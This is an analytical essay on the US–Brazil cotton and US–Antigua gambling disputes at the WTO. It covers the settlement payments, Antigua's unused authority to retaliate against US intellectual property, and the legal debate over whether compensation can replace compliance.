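Congress passed the farm law in February 2014. It removed cotton from the price and income support open to other major crops, so the counter-cyclical payments ended. The main replacement was the Stacked Income Protection Plan (STAX), a subsidized insurance policy that growers could buy for 20% of the premium. It paid out only when revenue fell across their whole county. Its guarantee was based on the prices expected at planting, so it offered less when the market was low, whereas the old programmes had paid more.

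The original WTO panel had not found that crop insurance caused serious harm to Brazil. The Congressional Research Service thought the new system looked compatible with WTO rules, but said nobody yet knew whether STAX would lead farmers to plant more cotton. The marketing loan, one of the two programmes the panel had condemned, survived in modified form.

American growers declared the case resolved. Brazil's ministers disagreed, and on 19 February they recommended asking a compliance panel to examine the new law. A day later the government offered to negotiate first.

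### The 2014 memorandum

The negotiations ended on 1 October 2014. Under USTR's *Memorandum of Understanding Related to the Cotton Dispute (WT/DS267)* (2014), the United States had 21 days to pay the IBA a final $300 million. The permitted uses now included cotton storage and transport projects, and research in which an American institution took part. Twice a year, Brazil had to send the United States a report covering every disbursement.

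The United States agreed to limit credit guarantees to 18 months, down from the 24 months that the new farm law permitted. It also agreed to charge fees that covered the long-term costs of GSM-102. The fees also had to be at least 90% of the OECD's minimum premiums for guarantees of more than 12 months, and at least 95% for guarantees of the full 18 months.

Brazil gave up the right to retaliate and all further proceedings in the case. Under a new "peace clause", it also agreed not to bring a WTO case against current US support for cotton, including STAX and the marketing loans, until 30 September 2018, when the 2014 farm law was due to expire. Its promise not to challenge GSM-102 has no end date and lasts as long as the programme stays within the agreed terms. The United States did not bind itself to those terms beyond 2018, so it may offer longer or cheaper credit, but Brazil may then challenge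 the programme.

The governments deliberately left open whether the United States had complied, notifying the WTO that their agreement does not "prejudge whether the DSB recommendations and rulings in the Cotton dispute have been implemented". Brazil also did not accept that STAX or anything else in the 2014 law was legal. The case ended after 12 years without a finding on the measures then in force.

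The official figures allow an estimate of everything the United States paid, if it made each monthly transfer on schedule.

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| First transfer, June 2010 | $34.3 million |
| 38 monthly transfers of $12.275 million, July 2010 to August 2013 | $466.5 million |
| Reduced transfer, September 2013 | $4.9 million |
| Final transfer, October 2014 | $300.0 million |
| Total | $805.7 million |

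The Congressional Research Service estimates nearly $496 million for the first three years, about $10 million less than the table shows, because it assumes equal monthly transfers from May 2010. The total is about $800 million with either figure.

About $60 million of the last $300 million was overdue, including the September shortfall. IATP, a US advocacy group that opposes the export of subsidized crops, puts the debt at $147 million, for the year after October 2013. That is too much, because the 2010 deal required payments only until the next farm law came into force, on 7 February 2014. The other $240 million comes to $60 million for each year of the peace clause on cotton, in which Brazil promised not to sue. That is about 40% of the yearly rate Brazil had received for not retaliating. Brazil had less to bargain with by then, since Congress had repealed one condemned programme and Brazil's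 rights over GSM-102 had fallen.

In *U.S., Brazil Cotton Agreement Protects Trade*, Crawford (2014), a member of the House Agriculture Committee from a cotton-growing district, made a similar case to voters for the payment. Crawford called $300 million "well short of ideal" but thought it was worth paying because the dispute put American products worth more than that at risk.

### What the IBA did with the money

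Three of the six seats on the IBA's board went to the cotton industry and three to government ministries. Its first executive director was a former president of Abrapa, the Brazilian cotton growers' association.

Spending began slowly. By 2012 the institute had completed two projects, support for a cotton conference and a study of the industry, and had 13 under way, according to Cotton Grower's *Projects Focus on Pest Control and Sustainability*. Eight of those under way dealt with pests, mainly the boll weevil, a beetle that destroys cotton buds. They mostly paid for technical advice to farmers and training for workers. The institute also helped farms meet labour laws and the standards of the Better Cotton Initiative, a certification scheme that buyers recognize.

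Some of the money funded work outside Brazil. The IBA put $10 million into a project run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and the Brazilian government's cooperation agency matched it (UN News, *UN and Brazil sign $20 million agreement to help cotton farmers*, 2012). The project later worked in Haiti and six South American countries.

Vieira Filho described Brazil as the fourth-largest cotton exporter in 2012, and it is now the largest. In 2025 it harvested a record 4 million tonnes and earned about $5 billion from exports, according to Editora Gazeta (2026), the publisher of a Brazilian cotton yearbook. The US payments may have helped, particularly against pests, but they were probably not the main cause of this growth. Brazilian output from 2009 to 2013 was already 62% higher than in the years of the WTO case, and the IBA had spent little for much of that time. All the US payments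 together were less than a fifth of Brazil's cotton export earnings in 2025.

### The West African producers

Cotton is a major export for Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali, known at the WTO as the Cotton Four. Their growers faced the same depressed price as Brazil's. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the four countries asked all WTO members to agree to end support linked to cotton production, rather than bring a case like Brazil's. At a 2013 meeting in Indonesia, trade ministers restated an earlier declaration on cotton and listed subjects for more talks.

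If the United States had stopped subsidizing cotton, the world price would have risen for growers in these countries too. The payment did not change the price, and it went to a competitor, Brazil, which could use it to grow cotton more cheaply.

IATP objects that the four countries received none of the money Brazil obtained. It compares the $147 million a year with a US aid plan for their cotton sectors, budgeted at $16 million in 2012. The claim that they received nothing is slightly overstated, because the IBA did pay for work in Africa. ANBA, a Brazilian news agency, reports a $20 million budget for a programme that the institute ran there with the UN Development Programme. The Agência Brasileira de Cooperação (2018), Brazil's cooperation agency, told the WTO that its African cotton projects had trained 5,200 people. However, some of that work did not depend on American money. The UNDP's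 document for the first project in the four countries gives a start date of March 2009, before the IBA existed, and lists the Brazilian government as a funder.

Even the full $20 million would be about 2.5% of what the United States paid, and it was aid that Brazil and the United States could give or withhold. The African governments had no part in setting the price, and the agreement gave them no claim on the money.

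### Cotton support after 2014

Cotton's exclusion from the main US support programmes lasted four years. In February 2018 Congress used the Bipartisan Budget Act to bring it back into Price Loss Coverage, which pays farmers when a crop's average price falls below a fixed reference price. The Act created a new category, "seed cotton", meaning cotton before a gin separates the fibre from the seed, and set its reference price at 36.7 cents a pound. The 2018 farm law kept this arrangement, and the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 raised the reference price to 42 cents.

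These payments closely resemble the old counter-cyclical payments. Both depend on the market price, and both go to farms with a history of growing the crop, whatever they plant now. No WTO panel has ruled on the new programme. To prove it illegal, a complainant would still have to show that it significantly lowers the world price today, when the United States has a smaller share of the market.

Brazil has been free to bring such a case since the peace clause expired in September 2018, but it does not appear to have done so. One likely reason is that winning would achieve little, because the United States could now block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

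The most recent complaint came in August 2025, when the US National Cotton Council asked USTR to add Brazilian cotton to a Section 301 investigation of Brazil. Section 301 is a US law that allows tariffs in response to foreign practices the government considers unfair. Abrapa (2025) answered that the Americans were reacting to Brazil's success as the world's largest cotton exporter.

### Buyout, interim payment or settlement

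People involved in the case have given conflicting descriptions of the payments. One reading is that they were a buyout, in which the United States paid for permission to keep an unlawful programme. Vilsack came close to saying so in June 2010, when he said in USTR's *U.S., Brazil Agree on Framework Regarding WTO Cotton Dispute* (2010) that he was pleased the deal "allows us to maintain our programs while considering adjustments". The amount supports this reading, because it matched the amount arbitrators had set for those programmes. On the same reading, Vieira Filho argued that the payments to Brazil should continue for as long as the subsidies did.

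But the United States never obtained lasting permission. Brazil could withdraw at three weeks' notice, and the payments had an end date tied to new legislation. In the same announcement, USTR said that the Framework "would not serve as a permanent solution". The 2010 deal was formally an interim payment pending reform, and Congress did eventually repeal the counter-cyclical payments. But the payments to Brazil did little to hurry that reform, and for more than three years the deal worked as a buyout that either side could cancel. The administration had always planned to wait for the next farm law, and when that law was late, it stopped paying Brazil and left the subsidies in place.

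The 2014 agreement was a settlement, since it closed the case for good and left the legal question open. IATP calls it Brazil's "unconditional surrender", while Embrapa, Brazil's public agricultural research corporation, presented it as an important victory against protectionism. Embrapa could point to real changes in cotton support and export credit, along with $300 million. IATP exaggerates, but it is right that Brazil gave up something valuable besides the old case. For four years the United States could run STAX and the remaining marketing loans without any risk that Brazil would ask a panel whether they complied with the ruling.

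## A right to retaliate that went unused: Antigua and Barbuda

Brazil got its money without raising any tariffs. Antigua and Barbuda (Antigua), a small Caribbean country, also won a WTO case against the United States and has had permission to retaliate since January 2013. There are no reports that it has used that permission, and the United States has paid it nothing.

### The gambling dispute

In the late 1990s companies in Antigua began taking bets over the internet, many of them from Americans. Wohl (2009), in *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute*, counts 93 licensed gambling organizations there in 2001. They had 1,900 employees, more than any other industry except tourism, in a country of fewer than 70,000 people.

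US prosecutors considered the business illegal. In 1998 they used the Wire Act, a 1961 law against sending certain bets by telephone and similar networks, to charge 21 US citizens connected with offshore betting sites. Jay Cohen, who ran one of the sites from Antigua, returned to the United States to fight the charge and received a 21-month prison sentence. A Texas lawyer, Mark Mendel, heard about the case and concluded that the United States was breaking a trade promise. Antigua's government hired Mendel and complained to the WTO in March 2003.

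The United States made the promise under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), in which each member lists the service sectors it opens to foreign suppliers. It had listed recreational services other than sport, and argued that it had never meant to include gambling. The panel had "some sympathy" with this argument but held that the wording of a commitment determines what it covers, regardless of what one party intended. In April 2005 the Appellate Body agreed that the Wire Act and two other federal laws broke the commitment.

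The GATS has an exception for measures needed to protect public morals, and the Appellate Body accepted that the three laws were necessary for that purpose. But a government that relies on the exception may not discriminate arbitrarily against foreign suppliers. Another US law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let American companies take online bets on horse races. The defence failed only because the United States could not show that its prohibitions applied equally to these companies.

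The United States had until April 2006 to comply but changed nothing. It asked the compliance panel for another chance to argue its public morals defence. The panel refused in March 2007 and found that the United States had not complied.

### How $3.4 billion became $21 million

Antigua then asked for the right to retaliate by $3.443 billion a year, nearly three times its gross domestic product (GDP). The figure came from a consultant's estimate of the gambling revenue Antigua had lost. The United States replied that the true loss was $500,000. According to *The WTO Gambling Dispute*, an early 2008 commentary for the American Society of International Law, the US calculation started with $47 million, the official figure for a category of Antiguan service exports that included gambling. The United States took 7% of this as horse racing's share, then deducted an amount for customers lost to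 competitors.

Antigua assumed that the United States would comply by opening its whole online gambling market, while the United States assumed that it would open only betting on horse races. In *United States – Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* (2007), their decision of 21 December, the WTO arbitrators wrote that the scenario each side assumed had to be reasonable, though not necessarily the most likely one. Two of the three thought Antigua's was not reasonable. The United States had defended its restrictions on moral grounds throughout the dispute, and the Appellate Body had accepted that they served a moral purpose.

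The third arbitrator dissented, which is rare. The dissenter thought Antigua could reasonably assume that the market would open, because the Appellate Body had condemned the three laws as a whole. The dissenter also thought the winner of a case could choose whichever reasonable scenario gave the highest figure, and saw no clear way to reconcile protecting public morals with opening one part of the market to foreign bookmakers.

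The United States could have banned online betting on horse races for everyone, and Antigua conceded that a total ban might well count as compliance. Neither side proposed using this scenario, which would have given Antigua nothing. The arbitrators therefore put a monetary value on Antigua's loss of market access, even though the United States could have complied with the ruling without providing that access.

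They estimated the loss in two ways. One used a consultancy's figures for Antigua's gambling revenue. The other multiplied the fall in the number of gambling employees by the average revenue per employee at listed companies. Wohl gives the steps:

| Step | From revenue data | From employee numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss in 2002–2006, compared with 2001 | $304 million | $196 million |
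| After allowing for competition from other countries | $164 million | $128 million |
| Horse racing only, at 11% of gambling | $18 million | $14 million |
| After adding 5% yearly growth in US demand | $23 million | $18 million |

The average of the two results is $20.5 million, which the arbitrators rounded up to $21 million a year.

The restriction to horse racing cut the award by almost nine-tenths. Without it, the average before growth would have been $146 million, still only about 4% of Antigua's claim. The dissenter also pointed out that Antigua would have had to compete with American companies in a fully open market, so even $146 million may be too high.

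The data were poor. Wohl cites an estimate that Antigua's online gambling revenue peaked at $90 million in 1999, which is hard to reconcile with a later fall of $304 million a year. The arbitrators asked the International Monetary Fund and the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank to explain their statistics. The Fund answered a week before the decision came out, and the bank had not replied by the time the arbitrators finished.

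### Why intellectual property

Antigua had won a case about services, so it was supposed to consider retaliating in services first. It argued that its economy was too small for this to work, since restrictions on American service companies would hardly affect the United States but would greatly harm Antigua. Intellectual property was a better target because the United States is a leading producer of films, software and medicines.

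The arbitrators concluded that Antigua had met the conditions for cross-retaliation and could retaliate for the whole $21 million by suspending its obligations under TRIPS, the WTO agreement on intellectual property. Brazil, by contrast, had to apply the first $561 million of its 2010 retaliation to goods.

### Threats and offers since the award

Antigua waited five years for final authorization to retaliate, which the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) granted on 28 January 2013. CARICOM, the organization of Caribbean states, reported that about a week later Antigua's trade ambassador, Colin Murdoch, said the government had heard nothing from Washington. Antigua was still open to a settlement. The United States criticized the move and, according to CARICOM, warned that it might further damage trade relations.

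By 2018 the two governments were arguing in public about what the United States had offered. The US ambassador to the WTO, Dennis Shea, told members that Washington had made repeated offers and that Antigua had responded with "extreme demands". Antigua's ambassador, Ronald Sanders, put his country's loss at $315 million and replied that no offer had reached 1% of the damage, as Jamaica Observer (2025) recounts. If he meant 1% of that total, every offer was below about $3.2 million. Sanders also told the DSB that Antigua was considering asking the WTO's Director-General for a mediator, according to WIC News' *Antiuga and Barbuda confronts USA over trade dispute*.

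Shea also objected that WTO rules do not provide for monetary payments. Nobody could order the United States to pay, but less than four years earlier it had paid Brazil's cotton sector $300 million. It evidently did not think the rules prevented it from paying when it wanted a settlement.

Antigua's officials have since lost much of their hope of a settlement. In January 2025 Lionel Hurst, the prime minister's chief of staff, said a settlement might take "another generation". He said the US Trade Representative's office would make the decision and that Antigua had not managed to persuade it. In August 2026 the New York newspaper Amsterdam News reported that the United States had still not paid and regarded the matter as closed. It also reported that Antigua had taken "little or no action" to use its right to suspend protection of US copyrights. The US trade office's page on the case, *Measures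 Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, lists the dispute as pending.

The $21 million is a yearly limit on Antigua's retaliation against American rights holders, so it does not build up into a debt under WTO law. Caribbean newspapers often write that the WTO ordered the United States to pay that amount each year, and they add up the unpaid years. Caribbean Life's *Antigua says the US will never repay it* gave a total of around $500 million early in 2025, while a year and a half later Amsterdam News gave nearly $400 million. Sanders's $315 million equals 15 years at $21 million, so his count seems to start in 2003, three years before the compliance deadline.

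### Why Antigua has held back

Part of the difficulty is measuring when retaliation reaches $21 million a year. Higher tariffs show up in customs records, but a copied film has no obvious value. Suppose Antigua let a company sell a $10 American film for $1. If each copy counts at the American price, the limit is 2.1 million copies a year, and the company earns $2.1 million. If each copy counts at the Antiguan price, the limit is 21 million copies. The United States asked the arbitrators to make Antigua explain in advance how it would stay within the limit, and Antigua replied that the arbitrators had no power to require this. The ASIL commentary predicted that the United States would challenge whatever Antigua did.

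This problem would have made retaliation contentious, but Antigua could have started with a small programme, well below the limit by any method of counting. Finding customers was a bigger obstacle, because the authorization releases only Antigua from its obligations, and other WTO members must still protect American copyrights and patents. The ASIL commentary suggested that Antigua might have to confine the copying to its own market and to works entirely of US origin. To reach the $21 million annual limit at home, Antigua would have had to use about $300 of unlicensed American material per resident each year, based on its 2007 population.

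A website selling unlicensed films to foreigners could have reached more people, but like the casinos, it would have needed payment services. Antigua's case for full access had assumed that the United States would stop interfering with payments to Antiguan gambling companies. Many of the website's sales would also have been illegal where the buyers lived. Antigua also had to change its own law. Wohl found in 2009 that the law still protected intellectual property as TRIPS requires, and that the government had not yet introduced legislation to suspend American rights.

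The likely earnings were therefore well below $21 million, while the possible losses were large. Tourism produced more than half of Antigua's GDP of $1.2 billion, and a third of the tourists came from the United States. If Americans spent about as much as other visitors, they accounted for roughly $200 million of GDP. A 10% fall in American tourism would have cost the country about as much as the entire award.

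No official has said outright that fear of such a loss stopped the retaliation, but the circumstantial evidence is good. Hurst described the United States as Antigua's most important trading partner and said that the government would "continue to massage that relationship". More recently, Prime Minister Gaston Browne said that Antigua had intended to support a UN resolution on Cuba but changed its position after a US warning about visa negotiations, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *PM says Antigua changed Cuba embargo vote due to ongoing visa talks* (2026). Although the vote was unrelated to gambling, the change shows that pressure over visas can alter the government's policy.

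Holding back from retaliation has not protected Antigua from US pressure. Since late 2025 the United States has restricted visits by Antiguans and announced a bond of up to $20,000 for visa applicants. Amsterdam News links these measures to a US request that Antigua accept up to 120 deportees from other countries, and to Antigua's refusal to host American military equipment.

In January 2013 the US trade office also argued that government-approved copying would deter foreign investors, especially in high technology. This may have worried Antigua, but the warning came from the government it was threatening to retaliate against. Investors outside the United States would have kept their rights, and the WTO had approved the suspension. The evidence that concern about investment held Antigua back is weaker than the evidence for fear of US reprisals.

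Another possibility is that Antigua thought threatening to retaliate was worth more than retaliating. Retaliation might have earned little and ended any chance of a payment, so in 2013 it made sense to wait for an offer. That reasoning has weakened with every year of inaction. A threat can bring a settlement only if the other side thinks it might be carried out, and the United States has had more than 13 years to conclude that Antigua will not retaliate.

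### Ecuador's unused authorization

When Antigua made its request, arbitrators had considered suspending intellectual property rights only once, in Ecuador's case against Europe's restrictions on banana imports. Ecuador asked for $450 million a year. In March 2000 the arbitrators allowed $201.6 million, and Ecuador could suspend intellectual property rights only for the part of that amount it could not cover by retaliating in consumer goods and certain services.

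Ecuador never used its authorization to retaliate either. In April 2001, within about a year of receiving it, Ecuador agreed with the European Union on changes to the import system for bananas. This is the best precedent for treating such a right as a bargaining tool.

However, the United States was also putting pressure on Europe. It had won a parallel case, was already charging retaliatory tariffs on European goods, and reached its own agreement with the EU in the same month as Ecuador. It is hard to tell how much Ecuador's threat added. Antigua had no large ally retaliating over gambling, and its authorization was about a tenth the size of Ecuador's.

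### Buying back the promise

On 4 May 2007, a few weeks after losing before the compliance panel, the United States announced that it would use Article XXI of the GATS to withdraw the gambling commitment it had broken.

Article XXI allows a member to change or withdraw a services commitment once the commitment has been in force for three years. The member must give notice and negotiate compensation with any other member the change may affect. Compensation is normally a set of new commitments in other services, open to suppliers from every WTO member. If the talks fail, an affected member can request arbitration. The withdrawing member cannot then make the change until it has provided the compensation the arbitrators find due. If it goes ahead anyway, members that took part in the arbitration may withdraw equivalent benefits from it.

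Eight members, including Antigua, claimed compensation. By 2009 the United States had settled with Australia, Canada, the EU and Japan, and talks with Costa Rica, India and Macao were continuing. In the settlements, the United States made commitments on postal services, research and development, technical testing and warehousing. These may have required little new market opening, because Wohl describes them as promises to maintain markets that were already liberalized. Antigua requested arbitration in January 2008, but no Article XXI arbitration has produced a ruling.

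The timing led to accusations of bad faith, though according to the ASIL commentary the withdrawal was technically within the rules. Wohl reports that no member had previously withdrawn a commitment in response to a WTO ruling. Withdrawal still differs greatly in law from the cotton payments, because once completed it ends the obligation, and the government may lawfully keep its restrictions from then on. The United States paid Brazil while still obliged to comply, and Brazil could cancel the arrangement.

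Article XXI also gives every affected member a claim to compensation, whether or not it has won a case. The West African cotton producers had no such claim when the United States paid Brazil. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, Article XXI is close to a liability rule, with arbitrators available to set the compensation.

The EU asked to take part in the arbitration over Antigua's retaliation in the gambling case because it feared that the result might affect its own claim under Article XXI. The arbitrators refused, noting that the procedure for withdrawing a commitment had "both a distinct legal basis and a distinct object". Antigua's $21 million was therefore based on the continued violation and did not determine the compensation for withdrawing the commitment.

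### Why the United States paid Brazil and not Antigua

Brazil's retaliation rights in 2010 were about forty times Antigua's, and Brazil could have used more than two-thirds of them just by raising tariffs. American exporters knew what they stood to lose, and business groups lobbied for a deal. Brazil's threat against patents and copyrights added to the pressure, but Brazil did not have to rely on that threat alone.

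Antigua's only leverage was its threat to suspend protection of US intellectual property. To carry it out, the government would have had to change the law, find customers for unlicensed goods and defend its accounting against an American challenge. Even if it had succeeded, $21 million spread over the US film, music, software and drug industries would have been a small loss. Those industries might have feared the precedent more than the money, but any such fear did not lead to an offer that Antigua would accept.

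A settlement with Antigua would also have been worth less to the United States than the one with Brazil. The payments to Brazil protected US exporters from tariffs that were days away and preserved farm programmes with many supporters in Congress, whereas the United States was already keeping its gambling restrictions at no cost.

Antigua may have asked for too much, as Shea claimed, but this is hard to judge because the two governments have not published the terms they discussed. The cotton deal offers a rough comparison. The yearly cash payment to Brazil was about 18% of its retaliation rights, and the same share for Antigua would be $3.7 million a year. If Sanders's account is right, the United States never offered even one year's payment at that rate.

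Antigua had lost far more for its size than Brazil, so the harm cannot explain the difference. The $21 million was nearly 2% of Antigua's GDP in 2007, while the yearly payment to Brazil was less than 0.01% of Brazil's. But Antigua had much less power to make the United States pay.

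## Whether the law lets a government pay instead of complying

The United States paid Brazil and gave Antigua nothing, but in both disputes it kept measures that the WTO had ruled against. Some lawyers think a government that compensates the winner, or accepts retaliation, has chosen a lawful alternative to compliance. Most writers on WTO law think it is still breaking its obligations and has only made up for some of the harm. The treaty supports this second view, though less clearly than those writers sometimes suggest.

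### Bello and Jackson

In the mid-1990s American critics of the WTO, including the presidential candidate Patrick Buchanan, complained that unelected officials in Geneva were writing rules for the United States. In *The WTO Dispute Settlement Understanding* (1996), the American trade lawyer Judith Hippler Bello tried to reassure them by pointing out that the WTO has no police or prisons and relies on voluntary compliance. A member that loses a case can withdraw its measure, keep it and compensate the winner, or keep it and suffer retaliation. Bello argued that the only truly binding obligation is to preserve the overall balance of concessions members have negotiated.

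Bello based this view on the GATT and cited no article of the DSU. Article II of the GATT forbids a member to raise a tariff above its agreed ceiling, but Article XXVIII lets the member renegotiate the ceiling and compensate by cutting other tariffs. Bello treated this exchange as the model for the whole system. The inference is weak, because Article XXVIII covers only tariffs and requires a government to follow a set procedure. If members could offer compensation instead of complying with any rule, they would not have needed a special clause for tariffs, or the similar clause that the United States used to withdraw its gambling commitment.

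The law professor John Jackson (1997), in a reply also titled *The WTO Dispute Settlement Understanding*, objected that international law in general has no police or prisons, so the WTO's lack of them does not show that its rules are not binding. He held that an adopted ruling creates a duty to change the measure, and that compensation and retaliation are a fallback if the loser fails to. In 2002 two other law professors, Warren Schwartz and Alan Sykes (who later co-wrote the commentary on the cotton arbitration), compared the WTO agreements to a commercial contract to defend the idea that governments have a choice. Jackson answered them at greater length in *International Law Status of WTO Dispute Settlement Reports* (2004).

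| Provision | Content | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| GATT, Article XXVIII | A member may raise a tariff ceiling if it restores the balance with other cuts | Bello |
| WTO Agreement, Article XVI:4 | Members must bring their laws into line with their obligations | Jackson |
| DSU, Article 3.7 | The first objective is usually withdrawal of the measure | Jackson |
| DSU, Article 19.1 | Panels must recommend that the loser bring its measure into conformity | Jackson |
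| DSU, Article 21.3 | The loser may have a reasonable period of time to comply | Schwartz and Sykes |
| DSU, Article 22.1 | Compensation and retaliation are temporary, and neither is "preferred" to full implementation | Both sides |
| DSU, Articles 21.6 and 22.8 | The DSB keeps the case under surveillance | Jackson |
| DSU, Article 26.1(b) | The loser need not withdraw a measure that breaks no rule | Jackson |

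The last provision in the table helps Jackson most. It covers "non-violation" complaints, in which a government argues that another member's lawful measure has deprived it of a benefit it could expect under the treaty. If the complaint succeeds, the other member has "no obligation to withdraw the measure". Jackson infers that a member must withdraw a measure that is unlawful. Article 26.1(d) strengthens the inference, because it allows compensation to be part of the final settlement of a non-violation case, despite the limits in Article 22.1. The negotiators were able to write a rule that let compensation end a dispute, and they wrote it for cases in which nobody had broken the agreements.

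Article 22.1 supports each side less than that side claims. According to Collins, Schwartz and Sykes argue that the text makes compliance merely the preferred option. Read literally, the text does not establish even that preference. It says that neither alternative is preferred to compliance, which would also be true if all three ranked equally. The word "temporary" in the same article is harder for them to explain, because a temporary remedy cannot permanently replace compliance. Their point about the reasonable period of time is weaker still, because a deadline gives a government longer to perform a duty but does not make the duty optional.

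Jackson also overreaches in places. By 2004 he was treating Article XVI:4 of the WTO Agreement as an important basis for the duty to comply. His earlier judgement was better. In 1997 he thought that the article begged the question, because a member's duty to conform to its obligations depends on what those obligations are.

Jackson admits that no sentence in the treaty settles whether a government may pay compensation instead of complying, although some of the diplomats who negotiated the DSU told him they thought they had settled the point. By contrast, under Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, members promise to obey the International Court of Justice's decisions in their own cases.

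Jackson turns to practice under the GATT, which the WTO Agreement makes a guide for the WTO. In the GATT's last two decades, governments treated a ruling as binding once the members had adopted it. Losing governments often blocked adoption, which suggests to Jackson that they expected an adopted ruling to bind them. But they may also have wanted to avoid embarrassment or retaliation, so the blocking is suggestive evidence at best.

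The history also offers a little support for the view that a government may pay instead of complying. Early drafts of the GATT may have mixed its dispute procedure with rules for rebalancing concessions. Jackson also concedes that what US officials told Congress in 1994 could be read as implying a right to buy out, but he gives such statements little weight because the officials were trying to get the WTO agreements approved.

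Bello gave up the legal claim in a 2001 review of one of Jackson's books. Bello wrote that a member that compensates or accepts retaliation "is not satisfying its legal obligation" but is reducing the effects of its failure to comply. Bello still approved of a system based on the recognition that it cannot force governments to obey.

Whether a ruling is binding can matter even if nobody can enforce it. In the 1970s the United States refused to follow a GATT ruling against a tax break for its exporters. When it later complained about other governments' subsidies, those governments asked why they should take its complaints seriously. American courts also have to consider international obligations when they interpret US statutes, so a ruling's legal status can affect domestic cases.

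Jackson also replies to Schwartz and Sykes that the benefits of WTO rules go largely to exporters and investors, who need to know what conditions they will face. The DSU describes "security and predictability" as central to the system. A company that breaks a contract can pay the company that lost money, but WTO disputes are between governments, which can strike a deal that suits them both and leaves the injured exporters with nothing. Jackson adds that a right to pay instead of complying would favour rich countries.

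Zimmermann (2011), in *Toleration of Temporary Non-Compliance*, writes that the academic literature accepts Jackson's legal conclusion "with the notable exception of Schwartz and Sykes". Zimmermann argues that the system nevertheless tolerates violations for a time, as a safety valve for governments that cannot comply by the deadline. Governments still have a duty to comply, but the consequences of ignoring it are limited.

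Few disputes reach that stage. By November 2011, the DSB had adopted panel reports in 154 cases, and arbitrators had set an amount of retaliation in 12 disputes. These figures probably understate how many violations last a long time, because some winners never ask for retaliation or settle before an arbitrator sets the amount. Cherie Taylor, a law professor, finds that losing governments have used gaps in the DSU to avoid complying for long periods, and sometimes permanently.

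### What states owe under general international law

General international law may supply the answer where the DSU leaves a question open. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed articles on what a state owes after it breaks an obligation. States have never adopted the articles as a treaty, but lawyers largely accept the main ones as a statement of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally.

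| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 29 | A state that breaks an obligation still has a duty to perform it |
| 30 | A state must stop a continuing violation |
| 31 and 34 | It must also make full reparation, by restitution, compensation or satisfaction (an apology, for example) |
| 35 | Restitution means restoring the earlier situation, unless that is impossible or the burden is out of all proportion to the benefit |
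| 36 | Compensation covers the damage that restitution does not repair |
| 49 and 51 | An injured state may take countermeasures to induce compliance, in proportion to its injury |

Under Article 55, states can replace these rules with special ones. *Ubi Remedium, Ibi Ius at the WTO* (Trachtman 2005) explains that WTO members have done so in part. For example, they need the DSB's permission to retaliate, which the general rules do not require. But the DSU has no rule that lets payment end the duty to comply. If the general law fills that gap, it supports Jackson's view.

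Posner and Sykes (2011), in *Efficient Breach of International Law*, interpret the Commission's articles differently. They think the best explanation of the rules on remedies is that states have "an implicit option to perform or pay reparations", as a party to an American contract can usually perform or pay damages. Under Articles 31 and 34 to 36, the violator pays for the harm it caused and no more. Article 51 requires countermeasures to be proportionate to the same harm. Posner and Sykes argue that the victim may no longer retaliate once the violator has paid, so a state can compare the reparations it would owe for a violation with what it would gain. They acknowledge that the drafters may not have understood the rule on countermeasures this way.

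Their reading works reasonably well when a violation is over. If a navy unlawfully sinks a foreign ship, there is nothing left to stop and money may be the only remedy. The reading fails when the violation continues, because Articles 29 and 30 make the duty to stop separate from the duty to repair the damage. Posner and Sykes do not address either article in their account of the general rules. A government that pays for last year's harm and repeats the violation this year has made reparation for that harm but is still breaking Article 30. The victim may also continue its countermeasures, because Article 49 allows countermeasures to enforce the duty to stop as well as the duty to pay.

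Posner and Sykes discuss a case that does not fit their theory well. France had restricted some flights by the American airline Pan Am, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. In 1978 arbitrators found the American response proportionate, although it probably cost Air France considerably more than the restrictions had cost Pan Am. The arbitrators thought the issue was too important for a strict comparison of losses. If a government could lawfully break its obligations as long as it paid compensation, the American response would have been excessive. Posner and Sykes call the judgement questionable, but it makes sense if countermeasures are meant to end a violation.

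Court practice gives Posner and Sykes some support. A study by the lawyer Christine Gray, which Trachtman cites, found that the International Court of Justice has generally not ordered states to perform an obligation or make restitution unless the parties had agreed to such orders. A victim may therefore get money at most, but the lack of an order to stop does not give the state permission to continue.

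Posner and Sykes also start from the unusual view that international law has no moral force of its own, and that states should comply only if doing so increases national or global welfare. If the economic argument is sound, that may be a reason to change the rules, but it does not show that the existing rules give states a choice about whether to comply.

### Pauwelyn's distinction between a right and its enforcement

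In *How Strongly Should We Protect and Enforce International Law?*, the trade lawyer Pauwelyn (2006) applies Calabresi and Melamed's categories to treaties in general and concludes that a property rule protects most rights under international law. A state that seizes another's embassy, for example, cannot keep the building by paying its value. It must return the embassy unless doing so is impossible or wildly disproportionate, and this exception does not apply to a continuing violation.

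A state can give up most of these rights, however. Under Article 20 of the Commission's articles, it can consent to an act that would otherwise violate its rights, and under Article 45 it can waive a claim. It can therefore accept payment for its consent. The exceptions are a few fundamental rules, such as the bans on genocide and slavery, which states cannot set aside by agreement.

Pauwelyn asks what happens when someone violates a protected right, a question Calabresi and Melamed did not address. National governments can enforce rights through courts and police, so the answer seldom affects what a right is worth. Between themselves, states have to rely mainly on compensation and proportionate countermeasures. A state can therefore hold a right that nobody may lawfully take without its consent, while a state that takes it anyway faces little more than the compensation it would have paid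 under a liability rule.

This explains much of the disagreement between Bello and Jackson. Bello described what happens to a government that refuses to comply, while Jackson described what it is legally obliged to do. Pauwelyn's example is the European Union's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, which the WTO had ruled against. The EU was obliged to comply or persuade other members to change the rules. If it did neither, the countries that won the case could still only withdraw concessions of equivalent value.

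Pauwelyn gives two reasons for insisting on compliance when enforcement is this weak. The first is that a strict rule may produce better behaviour even if states do not fully obey it. A government might set a speed limit of 40 miles an hour in the hope that drivers will at least slow down to 60. The second is reputation, because a state that breaks its word may find it harder to get others to make agreements with it. If payment were a lawful alternative, a state that paid would have broken no promise, and one of the main pressures to comply would disappear.

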